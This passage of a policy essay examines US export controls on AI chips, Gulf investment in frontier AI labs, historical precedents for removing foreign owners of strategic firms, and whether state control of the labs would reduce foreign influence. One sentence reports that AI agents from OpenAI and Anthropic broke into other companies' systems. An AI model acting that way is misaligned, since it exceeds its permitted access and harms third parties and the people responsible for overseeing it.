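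Washington had plenty of warning before the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. American officials were already investigating Megaspeed in October 2025, when The New York Times put its purchases of Nvidia equipment at about $2 billion. Nvidia said then that it had found no sign of diversion. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. The Commerce rule came ten months later, after The Information had already called it overdue in the headline *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

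Commerce also caused confusion when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025. Some exporters concluded that they could sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China without a licence, and BIS did not correct them until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS held the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and had never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the administration left a gap in the controls during that year, and that it is unclear how many chips passed through it. BIS may have the better legal argument, but a requirement that exporters reasonably doubt for a year does little to restrict sales, and the guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

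In its official announcement, the bureau that runs export controls said that its most important new control, the remote-access rule, was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). This hints at trouble inside the government. The bureau did not explain why others had written the rule, but its staff and budget cuts may have played a part, and so may disagreement over how strict to be.

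Once the government acted, its rule led the world's leading AI chip company to stop supplying a fast-growing region within days. The rule took effect on 19 November, and The National published *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) a week later. The halt may well have hurt customers with no link to China, and it could not bring back the chips already in the region or any models that Chinese companies had trained on them. Licensing seems to work much better at restricting future shipments than at undoing past ones, so a delay of a year or more does serious harm.

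### The bills before Congress

Three bills would leave less to the administration's discretion.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. It would do little about chip sales to the Gulf, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on the list of adversaries.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton proposed in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message from a server at a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Abu Dhabi could confirm in this way that a chip had not gone to China. The check would detect ordinary smuggling from any country,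 including the Gulf states. It would not detect remote access, in which the chip never moves, or someone in the building copying a model.

The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. If it worked, China would take longer to produce advanced chips in quantity, and the Gulf states would have a weaker Chinese alternative to American suppliers.

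In mid-November 2026 supporters were still trying to get the bills into the annual defence policy act, which often includes measures that would struggle to pass on their own. According to Hancock, the turmoil at Nvidia had given them new arguments. Hancock's article also includes the view that Congress has limited direct power because the executive branch grants the licences. That is true of individual licences under existing law, but Congress wrote that law and could require a licence for every large Gulf data centre, set a cap, or restore the control on model weights. None of the three bills does any of these.

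### Whose failure it was

G42 went from a capped licence to free access in less than eight months, without any new law. The cap shows how much power a licence gives the state over an overseas site, and its removal shows how easily the state can stop using that power. An advocate of state control can fairly say that a remedy this dependent on the officials of the day is unreliable, but the same officials would be in charge of a nationalized lab.

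Megaspeed adds almost nothing to the case for state control of the labs. It is a cloud company that bought chips and rented them out, and no frontier lab is known to have been involved. Nvidia could have sold it the same chips even if the government had owned OpenAI and Anthropic throughout. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would also cover chipmakers such as Nvidia, but the case for taking over Nvidia would have to be based on Nvidia's own conduct.

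The case does show a risk with Gulf partners. G42 and HUMAIN also rent chips to customers, and most of the planned Abu Dhabi campus has no settled users yet. A lab with machines in one building may know little about who is renting the next one. If a Chinese company were renting it, that company would gain computing power but no easier access to the lab's weights, and the remedy would be to inspect the Gulf company that rents out the building.

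The labs' own statements on export controls are better evidence of their character, and they are mixed. Nvidia and Oracle, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi, publicly attacked the diffusion rule. In April 2025, two weeks before the government dropped the rule, Anthropic supported it and asked BIS to make parts of it stricter. Anthropic had no data centres planned in the Gulf and stood to lose less than its rivals, but it was still a private lab asking the government to control the technology more tightly.

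## What governments have done when foreigners owned strategic firms

Governments were dealing with foreign owners of strategic companies long before AI. Some removed the owner, some limited what the owner could do, and a few took over the whole firm. This section covers seven cases, chosen because they are well documented and relevant to the AI labs. They lean towards intervention, because historians write less about governments that left foreign owners alone.

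### Radio, dyes and reactors

By 1912 American Marconi, a subsidiary of British Marconi, was the only important company operating radio stations in the United States, according to the Navy's history on earlyradiohistory.us. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and the Navy feared that it would dominate long-distance radio as well. In 1919 British Marconi tried to buy exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric machine that could send radio signals across an ocean. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) records an offer of just over $3 million for 24 transmitters, and later another $1 million towards development costs.

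Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted the government to own radio outright. Congress had shelved a bill for a naval monopoly after radio companies and amateurs opposed it. TWICE, a consumer electronics trade magazine, writes that Daniels and Stanford Hooper, the officer behind the Navy's radio policy, tacitly admitted that government control would stifle technical innovation. Rear Admiral Bullard, the head of naval communications, told Daniels he would rather have another job than support a government monopoly.

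Bullard and Hooper instead appealed to the patriotism of General Electric's directors, who called off the sale. The company then had no buyer for a machine that had cost more than $1 million to develop. General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), bought the British parent's 364,826 shares in American Marconi, and moved the subsidiary's business and staff into RCA.

The Navy had no legal power to force the sale. According to Howeth, the British directors sold reluctantly, partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American radio stations. Government purchase orders also gave the Navy some influence. American Marconi's general manager had earlier asked Hooper why his company received so few, and Hooper had advised him to get out of British control.

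The British shareholding was probably small. RCA issued 2 million ordinary shares to exchange for American Marconi's stock, so if the exchange was one for one, the British block was about 18%. RCA's founding articles allowed only American directors and officers, and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. The British could have kept an 18% block within that limit, although the magazine Radio Broadcast called the new company "100 per cent. American" at the time. American Marconi's dependence on its parent must have rested on more than shareholder votes, for example on shared patents and a shared network of stations.

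RCA also invited a naval officer to present the government's views at its board meetings, and Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings. The main harm was to competition, because RCA gained a near-monopoly on American long-distance radio.

The government treated an enemy owner much more harshly. In 1942 it seized General Aniline & Film, an American maker of dyes, chemicals and photographic supplies, under the Trading With the Enemy Act, which lets the government take enemy property in wartime. Officials held that the company's Swiss owners were a front for the German chemical company I.G. Farben. Time describes General Aniline as by far the biggest of 434 enemy companies the United States seized during the war, and reports the disputed interest as 93.5%. The seizure order in the National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)* covers about 2.5 million shares.

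The seizure made the U.S. government the owner of a large chemical company, and it kept the shares for 23 years. The Swiss holding company Interhandel sued to get them back, and Switzerland took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. The business did well under government ownership, with assets reaching $163 million and yearly sales $133 million, according to a separate Time article on the Swiss case. After a compromise with the Swiss, the attorney general sold the stock in 1965 for more than $329 million, according to the U.S. Court of Claims' *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). That judgment concerned American citizens whose shares in a related dye company the government had also seized, so the litigation continued for six years after the sale.

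General Aniline is a fair example of a government running a technical company without ruining it. But the government took the company only as part of seizing its owner's property, and returned it to private ownership once the claims were settled.

Nuclear power began as a state monopoly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned all fissile material and the plants that made it. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies own and run reactors under licence, but barred licences for any company that a foreigner "owned, controlled, or dominated". The stated concern was the common defence and security, because reactors use and produce material that can go into weapons. As a result of the rule, American reactor builders lost some foreign capital.

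Regulators could still approve a large minority stake. In 2009 the French state-controlled utility EDF bought 49.99% of a company that ran several American reactors, with safeguards to keep it from controlling them. Three years later, a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license a new reactor in Maryland because EDF owned all of the company that wanted to build it. In 2024 Congress relaxed the bar on foreign ownership for owners from India and most members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes none of the three Gulf states.

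The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a useful precedent for people who want AI labs to stay private, because Congress opened a dangerous technology to private firms and dealt with foreign owners by excluding them. Advocates of state control can answer that Congress opened only part of it. The government kept ownership of reactor fuel until 1964, and it still owns the nuclear weapons and the laboratories that design them, although contractors run most of those laboratories. Whether the precedent helps private labs depends on whether a frontier model is more like a power station or a bomb, and the nationality of a lab's shareholders does not settle that question.

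### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought all of it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened in the chipmaker Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The government feared that Europe could lose chip-making knowledge and capacity it would need in an emergency. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the minister accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company the executive owned.

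The Dutch order on Nexperia could last up to a year and let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm the firm or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The minister took no shares, and ordinary production could continue.

After some of Nexperia's directors complained to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes over how companies are run, the court went further. In October it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with a trustee. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), ministers had no part in this.

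China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers rely heavily on Nexperia's chips and feared serious consequences, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, citing constructive talks with the Chinese authorities. Taylor Wessing suspects that pressure from the industry influenced the decision. Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites.

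A year later, Nexperia had more or less split in two. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to the court-appointed officials overseeing the company, Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it lost. On 11 November 2026 the court confirmed that the officials could look for investors to buy a majority or minority stake, and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them or face fines of up to €300 million.

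Wingtech calls the officials' plans expropriation and will appeal. It is suing in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and a Chinese court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. The dispute has also hurt Wingtech, whose revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026. The officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia's business, because several large countries are introducing export controls and similar policies.

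The Dutch government could restrain Wingtech in Nijmegen, but it had no power over Nexperia's Chinese operations, and nationalizing Nexperia would not have given it that power.

The same difficulty could arise at OpenAI. If Washington made MGX sell its OpenAI shares after Stargate UAE was running, Abu Dhabi could respond by interfering with the data centre. The risk is lower at Anthropic, which has kept its training sites out of the Gulf. Washington would be freer to force a sale before a lab came to depend on a data centre in the investor's country.

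### British Steel

British Steel is the only recent case here in which a government took over the whole firm. Jingye, a private Chinese steelmaker, bought it out of insolvency in 2020 and owned 100% of it through holding companies in Britain and Hong Kong. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) gives a detailed account of the money and decisions involved.

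In March 2025 Jingye said that British Steel was losing £700,000 a day. It turned down a government offer of £500 million towards cleaner furnaces, which it thought was too small and had too many conditions, and announced plans to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that made steel from raw materials. Officials told ministers there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and advised them to focus on helping the local area.

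Officials discovered that someone was cancelling or diverting British Steel's orders of raw materials. A furnace that runs out of materials and cools is expensive and difficult to restart. Parliament held a special sitting on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The Act let the business secretary give the company binding instructions. The government's team shut representatives of Jingye, the company's Chinese owner, out of the works and the accounts, although Jingye still owned every share.

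For the next 15 months, the British government controlled the company without owning it. By the end of January 2026 it had issued 17 instructions and spent £377 million, with costs likely to pass £642 million by June and £1.5 billion in 2028 if spending continued at the same rate. The furnaces kept running, but output missed its target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old and earlier owners had neglected maintenance.

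UK ministers wanted a private partner to invest in British Steel alongside the state. They could not agree a sale with its Chinese owner, Jingye, that they thought gave taxpayers acceptable value, according to the UK government's *New legislation gives Government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*. InDaily Queensland's *UK nationalises British Steel in 'public interest'* (2026) reports that the state failed to find a buyer. Parliament then passed a nationalization law, and the government took ownership on 16 July 2026. The official reasons were to protect thousands of jobs and a domestic supply of steel for construction and defence, according to Kirka's *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026).

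The Conservative opposition objected that taking companies from their owners would deter investors and expose taxpayers to unlimited liabilities, according to Hansard's record of the debate, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). One member also complained that the bill's public interest test was not limited to the grounds it listed, so a later minister could interpret it more broadly.

British Steel was still in state hands in late 2026, and compensation was unresolved. Jingye called the takeover "outright robbery" and was expected to seek about £1 billion (Martin, 2026, *China firm seeks damages over state control of British Steel*). An independent valuer will decide what the company was worth. Peter Kyle, then business secretary, said it might be nothing (Naharnet, 2026, *UK nationalizes struggling British Steel*). Jingye said in a statement carried by AAP that the government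 had earlier refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that the company had "no value".

The government could intervene in British Steel more easily, politically, because its owner, Jingye, was Chinese, but the danger was that the furnaces would close because they were losing money. The company had already collapsed once, in 2019, under Greybull Capital, a London investment firm. A forced sale would not have worked because nobody wanted to buy the company on terms the government would accept.

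### US Steel and TikTok

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy all of US Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025 on national security grounds, mainly because a foreign owner might cut American steelmaking. Five months later, President Trump allowed it under the same investment review law, in return for a security agreement and a golden share.

The government's share in US Steel cost it nothing and pays no dividend, but the president can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters or production abroad, cutting promised investment or closing certain plants early. Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion by 2028. In September 2025 US Steel abandoned a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the veto.

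Nippon Steel kept U.S. Steel because it wanted to invest, while Jingye lost control of British Steel because it wanted to close the furnaces. The Granite City dispute also shows that officials can use a veto for purposes far from the original one. Keeping an unprofitable Illinois plant open had little to do with Japanese ownership, and officials who held a similar share in an AI lab might use it to protect jobs or punish a company they disliked. The company then has to keep paying for plants it would rather close.

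The TikTok case is closer to AI, and a Gulf fund benefited from it. The Chinese company ByteDance owned all of TikTok's American business. Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or to influence what they saw. In April 2024 it passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

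Trump then postponed enforcement several times, so the sale took place a year after the legal deadline. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app's data security and content moderation. MGX, Oracle and the American investment firm Silver Lake each own 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would have counted the venture as Chinese-controlled. Other investors hold the rest.

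ByteDance also licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data. Critics doubt that this satisfies the law, because Congress had barred continued cooperation on the algorithm. The forced sale reduced ByteDance's role without ending it. The government did not take over TikTok, and investors paid for the shares.

An MGX executive sits on the joint venture's seven-member board, so Abu Dhabi has a more active role there than it is known to have at any frontier lab. The US government evidently regards the UAE as a partner, since it accepted MGX, an Emirati state fund, as one of the owners replacing a Chinese one. If Lunate still held the ByteDance shares it had taken over from G42, Abu Dhabi was on both sides of the sale.

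### How the Gulf holdings compare

The table leaves out the reactor law, which dealt with a whole industry. The last row uses MGX's stake in Anthropic, the easiest Gulf holding to estimate.

| Firm | Foreign owner's share | Owner's home state | Would removing the owner have ended the danger? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Marconi | About 18% | Britain, a recent ally | Yes | Sale to an American company |
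| General Aniline & Film | 93.5%, disputed | Germany, an enemy, through Switzerland | Yes | Seizure, then sale 23 years later |
| Nexperia | 100% | China, a rival | Partly | Temporary veto; a court removed the owner's control |
| British Steel | 100% | China, a rival | No | State control, then nationalization |
| US Steel | 100% | Japan, an ally | No | Owner stayed, under a veto share |
| TikTok in America | 100% | China, a rival | Mostly | Forced sale of about 80% |
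| Anthropic | About 1.5–2% | UAE, a partner | Yes, for any influence from shares | No public action |

The Gulf stakes are much smaller than any of the holdings that led governments to act. Of those firms, only American Marconi had a foreign minority owner, and its British parent held a stake probably about ten times as large as MGX's in Anthropic. American Marconi also depended on its parent for its main business. MGX may have more influence at OpenAI through Stargate UAE, but selling its shares would not remove that influence, because the data centre contract would remain.

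Coming from a friendly country did not always protect a foreign owner. Britain had just fought a war alongside the United States, yet the Navy still wanted the British-owned company out of American radio. But the Navy negotiated a purchase, and Trump made a bargain with Nippon Steel, whereas the government seized the German owners' shares in General Aniline. The Gulf states host American troops and are buying American technology, so negotiation is the likelier precedent. If relations with Abu Dhabi broke down, the president could freeze MGX's shares under emergency economic powers, which would stop the fund from selling or voting them.

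British Steel is the closest precedent for a takeover, because selling Jingye's shares would not by itself have made the furnaces profitable. Similarly, the danger of Chinese espionage at AI labs would remain even if they had no foreign shareholders. British Steel is therefore a better precedent for Aschenbrenner's government project than for his complaint about the Gulf.

A bankrupt lab would resemble British Steel even more. If a lab could not pay for its compute and no private investor would rescue it, the government might take it over to keep the technology in American hands. A need for foreign money could be an early sign of that trouble. Anthropic, which had recently listed on the stock market, was far from that position in late 2026.

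Moving the machines out of a data centre in the Gulf is the equivalent of removing a foreign owner. This protects future models but not any that the host has already copied, and nationalizing the lab would not undo the copying either.

Forcing the sale of a foreign stake would also cost the government far less than nationalizing the company. MGX's shares in Anthropic were worth at least $20 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading, but other investors would buy them and the government would pay almost nothing. If the government took all of Anthropic, which was worth about $1.3 trillion at that price, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. American officials could not argue that Anthropic was worthless, as Britain could with British Steel.

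CFIUS could not order MGX to sell its shares if they carry no special rights. Congress could, using the TikTok law as a model. But a court might want stronger evidence of danger before it upheld such a law against a 2% shareholder from a partner state. Abu Dhabi might retaliate by selling its other American investments or delaying work on Stargate UAE. It would have much the same grievance if the government took over the lab and bought out its shareholders.

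## Whether the US government would be freer of foreign ties

A government that takes a company from a foreign investor ought to be less beholden to that investor than the company was. This is premise 5 of the argument for state control, that the state would be a safer holder of strategic AI than the labs.

### A president or a chief executive

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner told Patel that a private company with a six-month lead would hold the most powerful weapon ever built, and that leaving it there meant trusting one chief executive to be a "benevolent dictator". Patel replied that a president running a government project could do anything the chief executive could, and he named Donald Trump as the most likely president for 2025. Patel worried about either of them having control if AI advanced very fast, but preferred private companies if it advanced more slowly. He could find no case in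 which the government was obviously the better choice. He also thought nationalization would be almost impossible to reverse, which was a reason to wait for more evidence.

Aschenbrenner answered that the American military could already kill every civilian in the country, and that laws, courts and constitutional checks had restrained the government for more than 200 years. A government AI project would have similar checks. Congress would have to approve trillions of dollars for it and would ideally confirm the person in charge. Allied governments would have a say, as Britain did under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that agreement, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic work and agreed not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Developers would train the AI systems to follow the Constitution, much as military officers must refuse unlawful orders.

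Patel thought this record proved less than it seemed to, because American institutions had nearly broken several times. Eighty years without a nuclear war don't show that the risk was low, either. Dubach objects to Aschenbrenner calling his argument Burkean, because the conservative thinker Edmund Burke distrusted rapid changes to institutions, and a crash programme to absorb the AI industry would be a very rapid one.

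Courts and generals may well stop a president who orders a massacre, but they can do much less about a lawful decision that also happens to please a foreign investor. A chip licence looks the same on paper whatever the official's motives. The Constitution forbids federal officials to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent, but lawsuits to enforce this against Trump in his first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on the merits. The main conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover presidents.

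### Abu Dhabi's business with Washington

Some of the government's foreign ties are official. In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon dined with Trump and much of the cabinet, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's GDP, so the full sum is hard to believe. But even a fraction of it would give an administration that advertised the pledge a reason to stay on good terms with the UAE.

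The chip agreement followed two months later. The fullest account of it is a September 2025 New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 75 people, which appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. The administration said the UAE would get access to up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on American industry in return. Washington was therefore openly trading access to a strategic technology for foreign money, which is roughly what critics accuse the labs of doing.

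A government can reasonably make such a trade if the terms are good. Some of Trump's officials thought these terms were poor. They had wanted the UAE to promise first that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. David Sacks argued that further demands could sink the deal and that the two sides could settle security guarantees later.

The president's family has foreign ties too. Trump and his sons announced World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists all three sons as co-founders, and the company is also close to Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the deal a year later, and *How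 a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that World Liberty confirmed it to Fortune.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced its next large deal, in which MGX would use World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer invests customers' dollars and keeps the interest. World Liberty would hold the $2 billion for as long as Binance kept the tokens. At 4% interest, this would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Banking Democrats quote.

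MGX said it had compared several stablecoins on suitability, backing assets and compliance history. USD1 had very little compliance history, because World Liberty had announced it only about five weeks earlier.

The connection has since grown. In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49% of a company that World Liberty had set up to obtain a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The federal bank regulator had given the venture preliminary approval a few weeks before the report.

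Saudi Arabia and Qatar have such ties too. The Saudi sovereign fund, PIF, and an Abu Dhabi fund invested early in the venture capital firm that Sacks helped found, though the firm says the Emirati money was a "tiny percentage" of its funds. PIF also put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, after Trump's first term. In 2025 Qatar gave the Defense Department a Boeing 747 for the president's use.

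### What the Senate minority's report gets right

The most complete list of favours to the UAE is in *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee. The Democrats wrote it to support an accusation of corruption against a Republican president.

The report's account of the World Liberty purchase agrees with the main news reports. It puts the first payments at $187 million or more to Trump family companies and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) gives the same figures, but both accounts rely on the Journal, so they count as one source for the split. World Liberty separately confirmed to Fortune that the sale happened.

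The report is less careful elsewhere. It says the Binance deal raised World Liberty's market capitalisation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. Those figures must be the value of the USD1 tokens in circulation, because Sheikh Tahnoon's purchase had valued the company itself at about $1 billion four months earlier. The report also says G42 supplied American technology that improved Chinese missiles, but the Financial Times headline it cites has the phrase "UAE technology".

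It then lists ten government actions since January 2025 that helped the UAE. Some are striking, including the chip agreement and a $1.4 billion arms sale that went ahead over objections in Congress. Others are weak evidence of special favour. Ending the diffusion rule freed more than 120 countries from chip limits, and the government dropped a case against Binance when it was dropping cases against crypto companies generally. The tenth item is largely G42's own announcement about its part in Pax Silica.

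### Timing and proof

The order of events explains much of the suspicion.

| Date | Business tie | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | |
| March 2025 | World Liberty announces USD1 | White House grants Sacks an ethics waiver; CFIUS clears G42's stake in Cerebras |
| April 2025 | | Trump dismisses six National Security Council officials |
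| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces MGX's use of USD1 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | | Preliminary chip agreement with the UAE |
| November 2025 | | Licence for 35,000 chips for G42 |
| July 2026 | | Licence exemptions for G42 and others |
| August 2026 | Report of a 49% stake in the bank venture | |

The Times investigation that the Pulitzer Prizes honoured found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, but it found that some of the same people were involved in both. One G42 executive was working for World Liberty while G42 was seeking chips. Another wrote in text messages about getting Witkoff's help with the Commerce Department. The White House disputes that anyone asked for this help and says officials briefed Witkoff on the chip talks but he did not take part. The Senate Banking Democrats and the Journal both link people at G42 to the investment, and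 the Democrats say G42's chief executive and general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

A World Liberty spokesperson told Weiss that any link between the investment and the chip decisions was "100% false", and that the company shouldn't have to meet a standard that similar firms don't face. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Trump still benefits from the trust, however, so he keeps a financial interest in assets he doesn't manage.

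Saudi Arabia has no known stake in World Liberty, yet its company HUMAIN received a licence for 35,000 chips on the same day as the UAE's G42. This suggests that the November approvals did not depend on the World Liberty purchase. Sacks had also argued publicly for selling chips widely, which provided a policy reason for both approvals. But in July 2026 the UAE got exemptions that Saudi Arabia did not. The UAE's export controls, its position in the war with Iran, or the World Liberty purchase might explain the difference. The comparison is also imperfect because Saudi Arabia has its own ties to Trump's family.

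*The Business Press Is in Denial About Trump’s UAE Bribe*, an opinion article in The New Republic, argues that the Supreme Court has narrowed bribery law so far that only an almost explicit bargain counts. If so, the lack of such a bargain is weak evidence that the money had no effect, since people who understand each other need not spell out a deal. This is a fair point about influence, but a suspicious sequence of events is still not proof.

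An advocate who demands proof of a bargain before criticising the president should hold the labs to the same standard. No one has shown that a Gulf fund changed a lab's decision, so the case against Gulf shareholders rests on soft power, the unspoken pressure that Amodei described. If that pressure disqualifies Anthropic, in which an Emirati shareholder owns perhaps 2%, it must also count against the administration, because the president's family company sold a 49% stake to investors backed by that shareholder's chairman.

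Internal dissent also worked less well in Washington than at OpenAI, which dropped its "countries plan" in 2017 because employees threatened to leave. David Feith of the National Security Council, a leading opponent in the chip talks, favoured restricting foreign access to the best chips for at least a year. Trump dismissed him and five colleagues after a half-hour meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. She said her objection to Feith had nothing to do with chips, but his removal gave Sacks much more freedom to act.

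The best defence of the state is that these ties belong to one administration. Trump must leave office in January 2029, whereas Elon Musk can control SpaceX as long as he keeps his shares. Voters can remove an administration, and Congress could ban presidents' families from taking money from foreign officials. Representative Ro Khanna opened an investigation into the payments in February 2026, and senior Senate Democrats asked for hearings. But those remedies are slow, and a new president could not recover a model that someone had copied in Abu Dhabi under a previous president.

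### The forecast that went wrong

Aschenbrenner (2024) expected the national security establishment to recognize AI's importance by 2027 or 2028, lock down the labs and keep their work out of the Gulf dictatorships.

Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts two years later and found the technical ones much more accurate than the political ones. Aschenbrenner had been largely right about electricity shortages and about models that improve by spending longer on a problem. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI. An executive order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, used the language of the Manhattan Project and directed national laboratories to work on AI for science, but it did not take over any AI lab.

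The Gulf sites weaken premise 5 more than anything else in this record. Aschenbrenner asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the UAE. Yet the US government, which he thought would prevent such carelessness, approved the chips for Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. OpenAI and xAI wanted to build there, but they could not have installed the chips without the government's permission. It made the same choice as the labs, with more information about the security risks.

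A later government could choose differently. The Biden administration allowed G42 only a small number of chips, and Feith's plan shows that stricter ideas had support even under Trump. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the response would resemble the one to COVID, in which the government ignored the danger for too long and then acted drastically. Some of the dates he gave are in 2027 and 2028, so his forecast could still come true.

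Events in September 2026 partly tested this reply. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and 73% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The administration responded with a voluntary agreement. But this alarm was about accidents, and news that China had stolen a frontier model might produce a much stronger reaction.

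Even so, the possibility of a more careful government only partly supports the case for state control. State control would give each successive administration power over the labs, including administrations that welcome Gulf money. A government alarmed enough to take over OpenAI would also be alarmed enough to end G42's licence exemption, which it could do without a new law.

### Who would pay

The labs' spending would be large even for the US government. OpenAI's and Anthropic's long-term commitments total about $2.2 trillion, or $275 billion a year if spread over an assumed eight years.

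| Item | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| NASA's budget | About 25 billion |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, as a share of today's economy | About 100 billion |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments, spread over eight years | About 275 billion |
| National defence | About 900 billion |
| Federal deficit | About 1,800 billion |
| All federal spending | About 7,000 billion |

(The figures for NASA, defence, the deficit and total spending are for the 2025 financial year. The figure for the wartime and space projects comes from The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.)

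The government could afford this, which would be about 4% of federal spending. Aschenbrenner points out that America borrowed more than 60% of its yearly output during the Second World War. He told Patel that private companies could probably fund a trillion-dollar computing cluster, but that it would be "tough" and doing it quickly would require the government. Congress has shown little willingness to spend sums like these. The CHIPS Act of 2022, a major effort to rebuild American chip manufacturing, provided about $50 billion.

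The net cost would depend on what the state did with the labs. If the labs kept selling to the public, revenue would cover part of the cost. If officials moved the researchers to a secure site and used the chips for military work, as a government-led project might, taxpayers would pay much more of it.

Replacing the Gulf funds' share of this money would cost far less. MGX's entire first fund of $49 billion would cover about two months of the $275 billion a year, and it is spread over many companies. The demand for Anthropic's shares in November suggests that American investors could replace much of the Gulf money without a takeover. Replacing a data centre would be harder than replacing a shareholder, because a new site takes about two years to build, whoever owns the lab.

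Replacing a Gulf shareholder with general government borrowing would reduce foreign influence, even though some of the money would still come from abroad. The Treasury would probably borrow most of the cost of funding a lab, and foreigners owned about $9 trillion of its debt in 2025, including more than $100 billion held in Saudi Arabia. But a bond gives its owner no vote, board seat or relationship with the lab, and Saudi Arabia could sell its bonds without much affecting AI research.

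A government that took control would still have to decide what to do with MGX. It could do one of the following:

- **Buy it out.** MGX's shares alone would be a small expense, but buying every share of Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $2.7 trillion if OpenAI were worth the $1.4 trillion at which it was seeking funds in September 2026. That is nearly 40% of a year's federal spending.
- **Keep it.** In Aschenbrenner's joint venture the labs would resemble defence contractors, and contractors have shareholders. MGX could stay as a passive owner, perhaps under the Pentagon's rules for foreign-owned firms. The state would then control the lab without having removed the foreign tie.
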